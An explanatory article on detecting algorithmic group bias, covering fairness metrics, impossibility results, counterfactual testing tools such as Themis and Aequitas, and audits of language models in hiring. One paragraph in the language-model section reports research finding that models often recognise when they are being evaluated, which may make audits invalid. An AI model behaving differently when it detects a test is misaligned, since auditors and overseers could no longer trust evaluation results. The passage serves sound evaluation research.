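# Detecting and correcting group bias in automated decisions: discrimination testing, data repair and output modification

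## What group bias is and how to measure it

Group bias in automated decisions is a systematic difference in how software treats people who belong to different groups. The software uses facts about a person to produce a decision, or a score that someone else uses to make one. Banks use it to grant loans, employers to screen applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Much of this software relies on machine learning, which means it applies patterns found in past cases to new ones rather than following rules written by a programmer. Differences between groups can appear without anyone intending them.

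Studies of group bias compare a protected group, which rules against discrimination exist to protect, with a comparison group. The characteristic that separates the two, such as sex, race, age or disability, is the protected attribute. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019), a survey of ethical and technical problems in autonomous vehicles (AVs), describes two forms of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment means discriminatory intent, or formally different rules for different groups. Disparate impact means results that differ between groups, regardless of intent. Software seldom contains a written rule against a group, so most measurement of bias concerns results.

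### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove the bias

Deleting race or sex from a system's inputs often fails to remove bias, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Suppose a lender's loan officers used to turn down most applicants of one race, and many of those applicants lived in the same few postcodes. The lender deletes race from its files and trains a model on the old decisions. Because postcode predicts refusal in those decisions, the model gives it the weight that race would otherwise have had, and largely the same people are refused again.

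Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a decision rule can be biased between groups even if it never receives a person's group. The rule in their mathematical model receives only the person's features. In the limiting case, no member of one group has the same full set of features as any member of the other, so the features identify the group perfectly. A file with fifty ordinary columns can come fairly close to that even if no single column reveals much about the group.

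Deleting the proxies as well may remove information that bears on the loan. A postcode, for example, may hold information about the value of the house securing it. A lender with no record of group membership also cannot compute any of the measures below, so it has no direct way to find out whether the deletion worked.

### Where the bias comes from

One source of the group differences that proxies carry into decisions is unrepresentative data. A system trained mostly on one population tends to work worse on another. Lim and Taeihagh give the example of a car trained on data from a single country, which picks up local driving habits that do not hold elsewhere. The harm is harder to see in scoring. If the data contain little information that separates a group's good risks from its bad ones, the model gives most of the group's members scores near the middle. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk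 score models* (2023) reports that groups in which prediction is harder tend to get less extreme scores, and so are likely to be under-represented when a decision-maker picks from the top of the list. This can happen even when a group's scores are right on average.

Labels that record past discrimination are a different problem. A label is the recorded answer a system learns from, such as "approved" or "refused" for a loan application. If loan officers refused creditworthy people from one group, those people are recorded as refused, and a system that reproduces the records perfectly will reproduce the refusals too. More data of the same sort will not help, and neither will an accuracy test, because it compares the system's outputs with the same labels. In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), the US Justice Department and other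 federal agencies listed both historical bias in datasets and unrepresentative data as sources of discrimination.

Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict, even when the data are representative and the labels are accurate. A judge wants to know who will commit another crime, but the records show who gets arrested again, so Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as future arrest. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a tool that predicts arrest perfectly will still overstate how much crime they commit. A lender must similarly choose whether to predict who will repay, who will bring in the most interest, or whom a loan officer would have approved.

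Which remedy can work depends largely on the source of the bias. Collecting more cases helps when a group is underrepresented in the data, but it doesn't correct arrest records that partly reflect policing. The remedies Lim and Taeihagh list, which scholars had recommended for autonomous systems in general rather than for cars in particular, include testing software for discrimination and identifying the users it affects, removing bias from data with minimal changes, modifying a system's outputs to balance its effects between protected and unprotected groups, and using algorithms to certify that a dataset is free of bias. All of these require a measure of the difference between groups, and there are several to choose from.

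### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Group A is the comparison group and group B the protected group. An applicant counts as qualified if they would repay the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 420 | 200 |
| Approved | 360 | 160 |
| Approved and qualified | 336 | 140 |
| Approved but unqualified | 24 | 20 |
| Refused though qualified | 84 | 60 |
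| Refused and unqualified | 156 | 180 |

A real lender would not have all these figures. It learns whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate the last two rows. The data here are invented, so every figure is known and every common measure can be calculated by division.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
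|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ applicants | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved and qualified ÷ qualified | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved but unqualified ÷ unqualified | 0.133 | 0.10 |
| Qualified share of those approved (PPV) | approved and qualified ÷ approved | 0.933 | 0.875 |

The base rate describes the applicants, while the other rows measure the lender's decisions. Each of these decision measures has led to its own definition of fairness.

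Equal selection rates go by the name of demographic parity or statistical parity. Group B's rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 67%, of group A's. The EEOC (2024), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, has a yardstick for such ratios in hiring guidelines that date from 1978: a selection rate below four fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. By this 80% rule the lender fails. (The rule's legal standing is in doubt, since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the guidelines' reading of civil rights law unconstitutional.)

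The guidelines treat 80% as a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The lender's gap of 20 percentage points is about six standard errors, far more than chance would produce. If 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B had got loans, the ratio would also be 67%, but chance could easily explain the gap.

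The ratio also depends on which decisions are included. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined 4,197,168 job applications to 1,746 positions, all screened with software from one vendor, pymetrics. According to Fortune (2026), the company had tested for bias by pooling applicants across all employers and positions. The researchers analyzed each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, or about 185. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications submitted by Black applicants. The researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that they included only applicants who had given their race and tested whether each gap was statistically significant.

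In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains that pooling hides such gaps because a model can favour a group for warehouse jobs and pass it over for finance jobs. For example, if 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job, the warehouse might take 60 from the first group and 40 from the second, while the finance firm takes 40 from the first and 60 from the second. Each employer fails the 80% rule, but in the pooled figures each group has 100 successes out of 200 applications.

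Selection rates don't account for whether applicants were qualified. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who are approved. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, while equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match. The lender satisfies neither, because it approves 80% of qualified applicants in group A but 70% in group B.

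Predictive parity compares the share of loan recipients in each group who were qualified. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used group measures.

Group A fares better on the first three of these measures, but predictive parity seems to favor group B. Among approved applicants, 12.5% in group B will not repay, compared with 6.7% in group A. A lender accused of bias on the first three measures could therefore use equally correct figures to argue that it has, if anything, been lenient with group B.

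### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Take a group in which a share p of the applicants is qualified. The qualified people who get a loan make up p × TPR of the group, and the unqualified people who get one make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among those approved, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is therefore

$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR},$$

and solving for the false positive rate gives

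$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR.$$

For group A the right-hand side is 2.333 × 0.0714 × 0.80 = 0.133, and for group B it is 1 × 0.143 × 0.70 = 0.10, as in the table.

Suppose the lender meets two fairness standards at once, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a qualified share of 0.9 in both groups. The last two factors of the identity are then the same for A and B, but the first differs because the base rates differ. The false positive rate must be 2.333 × 0.111 × 0.8, or about 0.21, for group A and 1 × 0.111 × 0.8, or about 0.09, for group B. An unqualified applicant from group A would be more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from group B, and no model can change this while the base rates and the other two figures stay the same. The selection rates would also differ, at 0.62 for group A and 0.44 for group B. Their ratio is 0.71, the same as the ratio of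 the base rates.

Satisfying equalized odds would also violate the other standards. If group B had group A's true and false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.133, its selection rate would rise to 0.47, still only 78% of group A's, and the qualified share of its approved applicants would drop to 0.857. Under equalized odds, the two groups' qualified shares can be equal only if their base rates are equal or the lender approves no unqualified applicants, which makes both false positive rates zero.

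Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Here a positive prediction harms the defendant, and a false positive is someone wrongly rated as high risk. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County and found support for both claims. The tool came close to predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above on its ten-point scale. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended, the error rates then had to differ. Some critics had called ProPublica's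 cutoff of 4 too low, but a significant imbalance in error rates remained at the cutoff of 7 they preferred.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result about three conditions for systems that output a probability, or score, instead of a yes or no. Calibration within groups means that in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who do not have the outcome.

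The three conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Balance means that people with the outcome have the same average score x in both groups, and people without it have the same average score y. The group's average score is then px + (1 − p)y, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x + y) = y. Two different values of p can satisfy this only if y = 0 and x = 1. That means a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone who doesn't, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

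Any system that faces unequal base rates will violate at least one of these measures, so violating one is weak evidence of bad design. But these results use recorded base rates. If group B's rate of 0.50 comes partly from labels that record past discrimination, correcting the labels would reduce the conflict between the measures.

### Changing the stakes

The impossibility results also take people's behaviour as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, at a private cost c, and the favourable decision is worth an amount r, which they call the stakes. Complying raises a person's chance of the favourable decision from FPR to TPR. It therefore pays whenever

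$$c \le r \times (TPR - FPR),$$

and the base rate is simply the share of the group whose costs fall below that line. Whoever sets the stakes can move the base rate.

In this construction, the designer first equalises the true and false positive rates across groups by making some decisions partly at random, then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each complies. Because base rates are now equal, equal error rates and predictive parity are possible together. However, the same decision may now be worth more to a member of one group than to a member of the other.

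Three worked examples show how equalising base rates can affect the groups. In the first, the disadvantaged group has consistently higher costs of compliance. Without any stakes, 16% of it would comply, against 50% of the other group, and both reach 50% only if the disadvantaged group is given stronger incentives. In the second, the two cost distributions cross at a positive value, and the same high stakes for everyone raise compliance to 84% in both groups. In the third, they cross at a negative value, so equal stakes can produce equal base rates only by penalising compliance, which lowers the rates from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups. This is an example of levelling down, where equality makes the better-treated group worse off and nobody better off.

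The model assumes that people know how the system will judge them, care about the result, and can change the outcome the system predicts. Penn and Patty name tax compliance and benefit eligibility as settings that fit, and past criminal history and medical diagnoses as ones that don't. Lending is somewhere in between. Better loan terms might give applicants a reason to put their finances in order before they apply, but they will do little for someone who defaults because a factory closed. The result is an existence proof with no data behind it, and its construction gives the favourable decision to half of the people who do not comply. Penn and Patty say that it is not a recommendation for any particular use. They show that the conflict between measures depends on an assumption about behaviour, and that dropping the assumption can mean treating groups differently in another way.

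### Which measure suits which decision

For most decisions, then, someone has to choose which measure to satisfy. In lending there is a good case for equal opportunity, because the people with the clearest complaint are those who would have repaid but were refused. The gap between 0.80 and 0.70 amounts to 20 such people in group B. Equal selection rates are harder to defend here. To approve 60% of group B, the lender would have to make 240 loans to a group with 200 qualified applicants, so at least 40 would go to people who cannot repay, and defaulting harms the borrower too. Predictive parity, or calibration if the system produces a score, matters to whoever acts on the result. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 0.7 means different things for groups A and B, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat the two groups differently.

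Hiring is different, mainly because qualification is hard to observe. An employer never sees the work of the people it turned away, and its ratings of the people it hired may carry the bias under investigation. Selection rates require only counts of applicants and offers. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may favour equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A low ratio of selection rates is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of bias. The EEOC guidelines take roughly this approach, since they let an employer defend a procedure that has an adverse impact with evidence that it predicts job performance.

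Forcing the rates to match can also be unfair to individuals. If group A needs a score of 0.6 and group B a score of 0.5, two people from different groups who both score 0.55 get different decisions. This violates what Benítez-Peña and colleagues call individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. They also note that strict consistency between similar individuals can leave the gap between groups unchanged.

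Where safety is at issue, errors do the harm, so error rates are the natural measure. A screening test for a disease should find the same share of sick people in every group, so it should flag a larger share of a group in which the disease is more common. The 80% rule is a poor guide here. A test that finds 98% of the sick in one group and 90% in another passes easily, with a ratio of 0.92, but it misses five times as large a share of the sick in the second group. For a system whose only task is to detect people, such as a car's pedestrian detector, the figure to compare is the miss rate, which is the share of the pedestrians present that it fails to find. Everyone in that count is a pedestrian, so the base rate is 1 in every group and the conflict over unequal base rates does not arise.

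## Test a program by running it on generated inputs

The measures in the lending example use decisions that the lender has already made. Anyone who can run the lender's program can test it without those decisions. They invent an applicant, run the program, change only the applicant's group, and run it again. If the decision changes, group membership caused the change, because nothing else differed. Past decisions rarely allow this comparison, because two real applicants from different groups nearly always differ in other ways too.

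*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduces Themis, a tool built around this experiment. Software testers usually need to know the correct output for every test, but an invented loan application may not have one. Themis instead compares two outputs of the same program, so it can generate its tests automatically. It has to run the program but does not need to read its code.

### From an input schema to two scores

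The user first writes an input schema, a list of every attribute the program takes and the values each one can have. For the lender, the attributes might be group, income band, savings band, employment status and loan amount. Themis handles only attributes with a fixed list of values, so the user must divide continuous quantities such as income into bands. The user also chooses which attributes to test, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then draws random applicants from the schema, with each listed value of an attribute equally likely, and computes two scores from the program's outputs.

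The group discrimination score is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of test inputs that get the favourable output. If a program approves 35% of one group and 20% of another, the score is 15%. With two protected attributes, such as race and age, each combination counts as a group. The lender's 0.20 gap in selection rates comes from the same subtraction, but uses real applicants instead of generated ones.

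The causal discrimination score is the share of test inputs whose output changes when only the protected attribute changes. Themis generates an applicant, runs the program, and then tries the other values of the protected attribute until one changes the decision or none remain. This score cannot be computed from the lending table, because the table records each applicant's decision only for their actual group.

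Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, a paper on the tool's second version, use a toy loan program with invented races that shows how far the two scores can diverge. Its rules amount to this:

| Income | Green or orange applicant | Applicant of any other race |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | Refuse | Approve |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| Above $100,000 | Approve | Approve |

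If the three income bands are equally common, the program approves two thirds of people of each race. The group score for race is zero because the program favours some races in one band and the others in the next, and these differences cancel out. But changing a person's race can reverse the decision for everyone in the lower two bands, so the causal score is two thirds. Themis measured it at 66.9%.

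The group score never exceeds the causal score when both are computed over all possible inputs. Suppose a program approves 60% of all possible applicants in group A and 40% in group B. Every possible applicant in group A has a twin in group B with the same other attributes. If twins always got the same decision, the two rates would be equal. A difference of 20 points requires at least 20% of the pairs of twins to get different decisions.

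### How many runs are enough

Running a program on all possible inputs is seldom practical. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, give 4.13 × 10¹⁵ as the number of possible inputs for one dataset with 19 features. Themis samples instead, and after each new input it computes the margin of error

$$\text{error} = z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}},$$

where r is the number of inputs sampled so far. For the group score, p is the share of a group's inputs that the program approved. For the causal score, it is the share of inputs whose output changed. The confidence level fixes z, which is 2.576 for 99%. Themis stops once the error is below the margin that the user chose.

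For a margin of 0.05 at p = 0.5, the test needs about 664 inputs (2.576² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²). This is the worst case, because p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5. At p = 0.1, about 239 inputs are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number of inputs. Themis makes a minimum number of runs before it first checks the error. Otherwise, a few identical results at the start would give p = 0 and an error of zero, and the test would stop immediately.

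The figure of 664 is the number of sampled applicants. A causal test with two groups runs the program twice for each applicant, so it takes about 1,328 runs. A group test draws a separate sample for each group. Themis caches every output, so it can reuse a run from the group score on race for the causal score or for a test of age.

Testing requires far more computation when the user does not know which attributes to suspect. A program with 13 attributes has 8,191 possible sets of them to test, and one with 20 has more than a million. Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets. Once a set scores above the user's threshold, Themis skips every larger set that contains it, because those sets must score at least as high. Galhotra and colleagues call this pruning. For example, if changing race alone reverses the decision for 30% of applicants, then changing race, age or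 both must reverse it for at least 30%. Group scores also cannot fall when attributes are added, because dividing groups into smaller ones either widens the range between the highest and lowest approval rates or leaves it unchanged.

### What Themis found in programs built to be fair

Galhotra and colleagues tested 8 software systems in various configurations, for a total of 20 instances. Some used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and others used German records to predict whether a person was a good credit risk. Twelve of the instances used methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination by race or gender. The other eight used standard machine learning.

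One of the twelve was a decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of questions) modified to be fair on gender. It scored 0.52% for gender on the group measure but 11.27% on the causal one. For race it scored 36.55% and 38.40%. Another instance, trained to be fair on race, scored 0.08% for race on both measures and about 35% for gender, so it would have passed a test limited to race.

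Combinations of attributes produced still higher scores. Changing gender, marital status, race or some mixture of them reversed the decision tree's output for 77.2% of inputs. One of the standard systems had a causal score of 0.05% for race but 98.1% for race and country together. Scores for combinations need some caution, because an applicant counts if even one altered version gets a different decision, and many countries combined with several races produce a lot of versions.

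Galhotra and colleagues also report that the standard systems typically discriminated less than those designed for fairness, with the exception of logistic regression. Part of the reason may be that the designers were mostly trying to equalise selection rates among real people, and doing so with a different cutoff for each group raises the causal score. A high causal score therefore does not prove that a method failed to do what its designers intended. This does not explain the decision tree's result on race, however, because its training was meant to equalise outcomes by gender.

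Seven of the published pairs of scores seem to contradict the theorem that the group score cannot exceed the causal score. The largest gap is for a modified logistic regression, which scored 8.90% for gender on the group measure and 7.20% on the causal one. Sampling error probably explains these results. The theorem applies to exact scores over all possible inputs, but Themis estimates each score from a random sample, so the group estimate can come out higher than the causal one. Repeated measurements of the same program vary by similar amounts. The decision tree's causal score for race was 38.40% in one experiment and 36.6% in another, a difference of 1.8 points, though its score for gender barely changed, from 11.27% to 11.2%. Differences of a point or two between scores therefore mean little, but the tree's gap between 0.52% and 11.27% is too large to attribute to sampling error.

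To measure the benefit of pruning, Galhotra and colleagues searched each instance for every set of attributes with a score of at least 75%, at 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. Pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for group scores and 148 for causal scores. A few extreme cases raise these averages. One search shrank from 7,033,150 tests to 672, while another needed almost as many tests as before. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, are 151 and 26. Pruning helps most with programs that discriminate heavily, because small sets of attributes reach the threshold early and many larger sets then don't need testing.

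### Impossible applicants

Uniform sampling makes a generated 19-year-old as likely to be a widowed surgeon as a generated 60-year-old. A causal score of 11% therefore describes 11% of the possible combinations of attributes, and the share of actual applicants affected may be very different. The score overstates the harm if the program mistreats only combinations that nobody has, and understates it if the program mistreats one narrow combination that thousands of applicants share.

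Themis can also test a program on a list of real applicants, or on inputs drawn to match a description of them. Galhotra and colleagues call the discrimination measured this way apparent discrimination. They still see a use for testing the full range of inputs, because limiting a test to realistic ones can hide discrimination that the program is capable of. A lender deciding whether to release a program has reason to run both tests. The test on realistic inputs estimates the effect on its present customers, and the test on the full range may reveal a fault that would affect different customers.

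Even when a tester starts from real people, the altered copies may be unrealistic. If a tester changes a man's gender to female but leaves his family role as "husband", the program receives a combination that was absent from its training data, and its output may reflect that oddity more than any bias. The problem persists in recent tools. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that changing protected attributes in all combinations may create unrealistic people.

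*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) also adjusts the attributes related to the protected one. It first measures how much information the protected attribute carries about each of the others. If the links are weak, it changes only the protected attribute. If they are strong, it trains a neural network to compress each record into a form from which a second network cannot recover the protected attribute, then rebuilds the record with that attribute's new value. Dahal and Kacker compared it with two other generators on seven datasets, counting the altered records that were both natural and closer to the original than those of the competing methods. TabChange had the higher rate of such records in 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute and 3 of 4 that changed several. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also updates dependent attributes for programs with explicit rules, but still uses a version of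 Themis to find discriminatory inputs in neural networks.

However, realistic inputs can make the results harder to interpret. If the method lowers an applicant's income when it changes her gender, the decision may change because of her income. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether the lender may use income at all.

### Proxies and justified differences

Flipping one attribute also fails to detect proxies. The lender that deleted race from its files trained a model that relied on postcode instead. Changing an applicant's race leaves the postcode unchanged, so the decision stays the same and the causal score is zero. The group score on generated inputs is also zero, because Themis assigns postcodes without regard to race. The gap appears only among real applicants, whose postcodes and race are linked. FairTest searches recorded decisions about real people for groups that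 fare worse.

In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) consider a bank whose system learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. A test that changes only the applicant's stated religion finds no discrimination, because the old posts stay the same. They propose that a regulator inspect all the inputs the bank uses and check whether these reveal anything about protected attributes beyond what permitted inputs reveal. The check has to cover combinations of inputs. For example, men and women might own pets at the same rate, but if pet ownership is associated with high salaries only among men, pet ownership and salary together predict an applicant's gender better than salary alone.

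The regulator must also know how the bank computes its inputs. In another example, a bank converts salaries into its own units and sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so a permitted input secretly encodes gender.

The hardest part is deciding which differences are justified. Themis gave the toy loan program a group score of 50.4% for income, but lenders are supposed to consider income. Galhotra and colleagues leave such choices to the user, and note that a program for recognising cats should discriminate between cats and dogs. Chockler and Halpern have the regulator declare some inputs "allowed". A system is then fair if changing the protected attributes while holding the allowed inputs fixed never changes a decision.

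Suppose a program grants every small loan but grants large loans only to people with high salaries, and suppose all men have high salaries and all women have low ones. If salary is not an allowed input, changing a woman's gender also changes her salary, so the refusal of a large loan becomes an approval and the program counts as unfair. If salary is allowed, the tester holds it fixed while changing gender, so the decision stays the same and the program counts as fair.

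Allowing an input can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the data also includes a measure of impulsivity that is low for women and high for men, and the program approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so the system is fair when no inputs are allowed. If salary is allowed, testing a woman again keeps her salary low but changes her impulsivity to high, and the program refuses her.

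Chockler and Halpern would require the bank to show a business necessity for each allowed input, but they acknowledge that people will disagree about what qualifies. In one of their cases, a state government prefers graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, and this preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Running the program on more inputs would not show whether the preference is legitimate.

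They do suggest limiting the tests to real applicants. With 1,000 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, and proving a system fair for all of them may be infeasible. The regulator can instead check a large sample of people who actually applied, because each person requires only as many runs as there are combinations of protected attributes. This also avoids most of the impossible applicants, although changing a real applicant's protected attributes can still produce an impossible copy.

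### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Random sampling works well for estimating how common discriminatory inputs are, but poorly for finding them when they are rare. If one input in 1,000 is discriminatory, a random sample of 664 has about a 51% chance of containing none. Later tools therefore search for discriminatory inputs.

Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) describe in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, works in two stages. A global search samples at random until it finds some people whose outcome depends on the protected attribute. A local search then moves one other attribute of each person a step up or down and tests whether the new person's outcome also depends on the protected attribute. This should work if similar inputs usually get similar outputs, because discriminatory inputs will then lie close together. The most elaborate version of the local search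 tracks which attributes and directions have led to discriminatory inputs and tries those more often.

Udeshi and colleagues tried this on six models that predicted income from census data, with gender as the protected attribute. For a model designed to be fair, 3.45% of the inputs from random testing were discriminatory, against 70.32% of those from the directed search. Across all six models, the directed search was on average 9.6 times as effective as random testing. The 70.32% measures the success of the search, not the rate of discrimination, which Udeshi and colleagues estimated separately, from random inputs, at 3.86%.

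The inputs a search finds can also help repair the model. Udeshi and colleagues added some of them to the training data, retrained the model, and repeated this for as long as the estimated share of discriminatory inputs fell. The share fell by 43.2% on average, but only from 3.86% to 2.89% for the model designed to be fair. Because a generated input comes without a correct label, Udeshi and colleagues suggest labeling it by a majority vote among several models. If those models all learned from the same biased records, the vote may reproduce the bias.

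For neural networks, testers can use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. They follow the gradient towards the boundary between approval and refusal, where switching the person's group is most likely to change the decision. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined gradients with clustering, extended the method to text, and reported that retraining reduced discrimination by 57% to 60% on average. Computing gradients normally requires access to the model's internals, but *MAFT* (2024) estimates them from outputs alone. It matched the best method with full access and far outperformed Aequitas.

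A search that reports more discrimination may only be generating more people who could not exist. *Latent Imitator* (2023) notes that earlier generators don't guarantee natural inputs, and it limits its search to realistic ones. Du and Chen's method, CausalFT, uses the links between attributes to vary the test inputs instead. It picks the attribute that the protected one influences most, such as marital status for age, and keeps the test people varied in both while the generator alters the rest. It improved existing generators in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. However, it counts a pair of people as evidence of discrimination even if they differ in both attributes, so a decision that depends only on marital status could count as age discrimination.

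The number of discriminatory inputs found does not measure the gap between groups. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that tools that search for them typically report that such inputs exist without testing whether group differences are statistically significant. A lender with 10,000 examples from Aequitas can use them for debugging, but needs a random sample to learn how common such inputs are.

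### Testing language models

The text a language model reads when it screens job applicants may have no field for race, so testers usually change the applicant's name instead. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen language models, each with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles written for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model had to answer yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview.

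GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. It treated the two candidates differently in 5.8% of pairs, which corresponds to the causal score, but the gap in selection rates was only (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B treated them differently in 15.2% of pairs, with a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Of the thirteen models released since 2024, none significantly favoured White names and nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

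The causal score is harder to interpret here than for a loan program, because language models also change their answers for trivial reasons. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three models, using rules such as "a paraphrase should not change the output". The average failure rate was 18%, but some failures were false alarms, since rewording can alter meaning. Some of Llama's 15.2% may likewise be a reaction to any change of name, and swapping one White name for another would measure how much. Such random reactions largely cancel out when groups are compared, so the group score is often the safer guide to bias in language models.

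Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made such a comparison by sending 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. When two applications had identical content, the models rated them as tied whether the detail that varied was race or a hobby. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that order significantly affected which of two résumés a model chose, while names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste made little or no difference in any of four models. A tester who always lists group A first could mistake the effect of order for group bias. Running every pair in both orders prevents this mistake.

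Many uses of language models don't produce a yes-or-no decision to compare. *GenFair* (2025) generates varied prompts that combine several protected attributes and compares the tone of the paired answers. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a software testing standard so that each test specifies the prompts, how to collect the responses and how to judge whether they are fair. Judging fairness adds a source of error that Themis does not have, because a colder reply may not lead to a worse outcome for the person who receives it. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents case studies of the opposite error, in which a discriminatory system passes common tests.

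Language models may also recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and warn that the results are not valid if the models then behave differently. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study almost always recognised an audit whose purpose was obvious. This does not show that they would discriminate more in real use, but it makes finding no bias in such an audit less reassuring.

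Hiring tests of language models need realistic prompts because simple ones can miss bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) began with simple tests, in which earlier studies had found that telling the model to avoid bias was enough to remove it. Adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction such as to accept only the top 10% of candidates produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since superseded. An employer testing a newer model would do well to use the full prompt from its own hiring process rather than a bare profile with a changed name.

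## Search recorded decisions for groups that fare worse

Regulators, journalists and refused applicants usually cannot run a lender's program, but they can sometimes obtain a record of its past decisions. An auditor can use this record to find proxies that a test on invented applicants misses, but not to prove that group membership caused a gap in outcomes between groups. The record is only a sample, so the auditor first has to check whether chance could explain the gap.

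### How certain is a gap?

In the lending example, the lender approved 60% of 600 applicants from group A and 40% of 400 from group B. If these people are a random sample of the lender's applicants, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{600}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{400}} = 0.032.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 0.138 to 0.262. This interval excludes a gap of zero or of a few percentage points.

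Suppose that 20 of the applicants in group B are over 60, and that the lender approved 8 of them. Their gap with group A is again 20 points, but the standard error rises to 0.111 and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.42. These figures are compatible with equal treatment and with a gap twice as large as group B's overall gap. With one fewer approval, the interval would have excluded zero. Even if the true gap is 20 points, a sample of 20 people will show a significant gap only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 50 people.

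Error rates are based on even fewer people. If 10 of the 20 people were qualified, their true positive rate depends on only 10 decisions. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, counts only a subgroup's truly safe items when it compares false positive rates, because the subgroup's full count would overstate the evidence.

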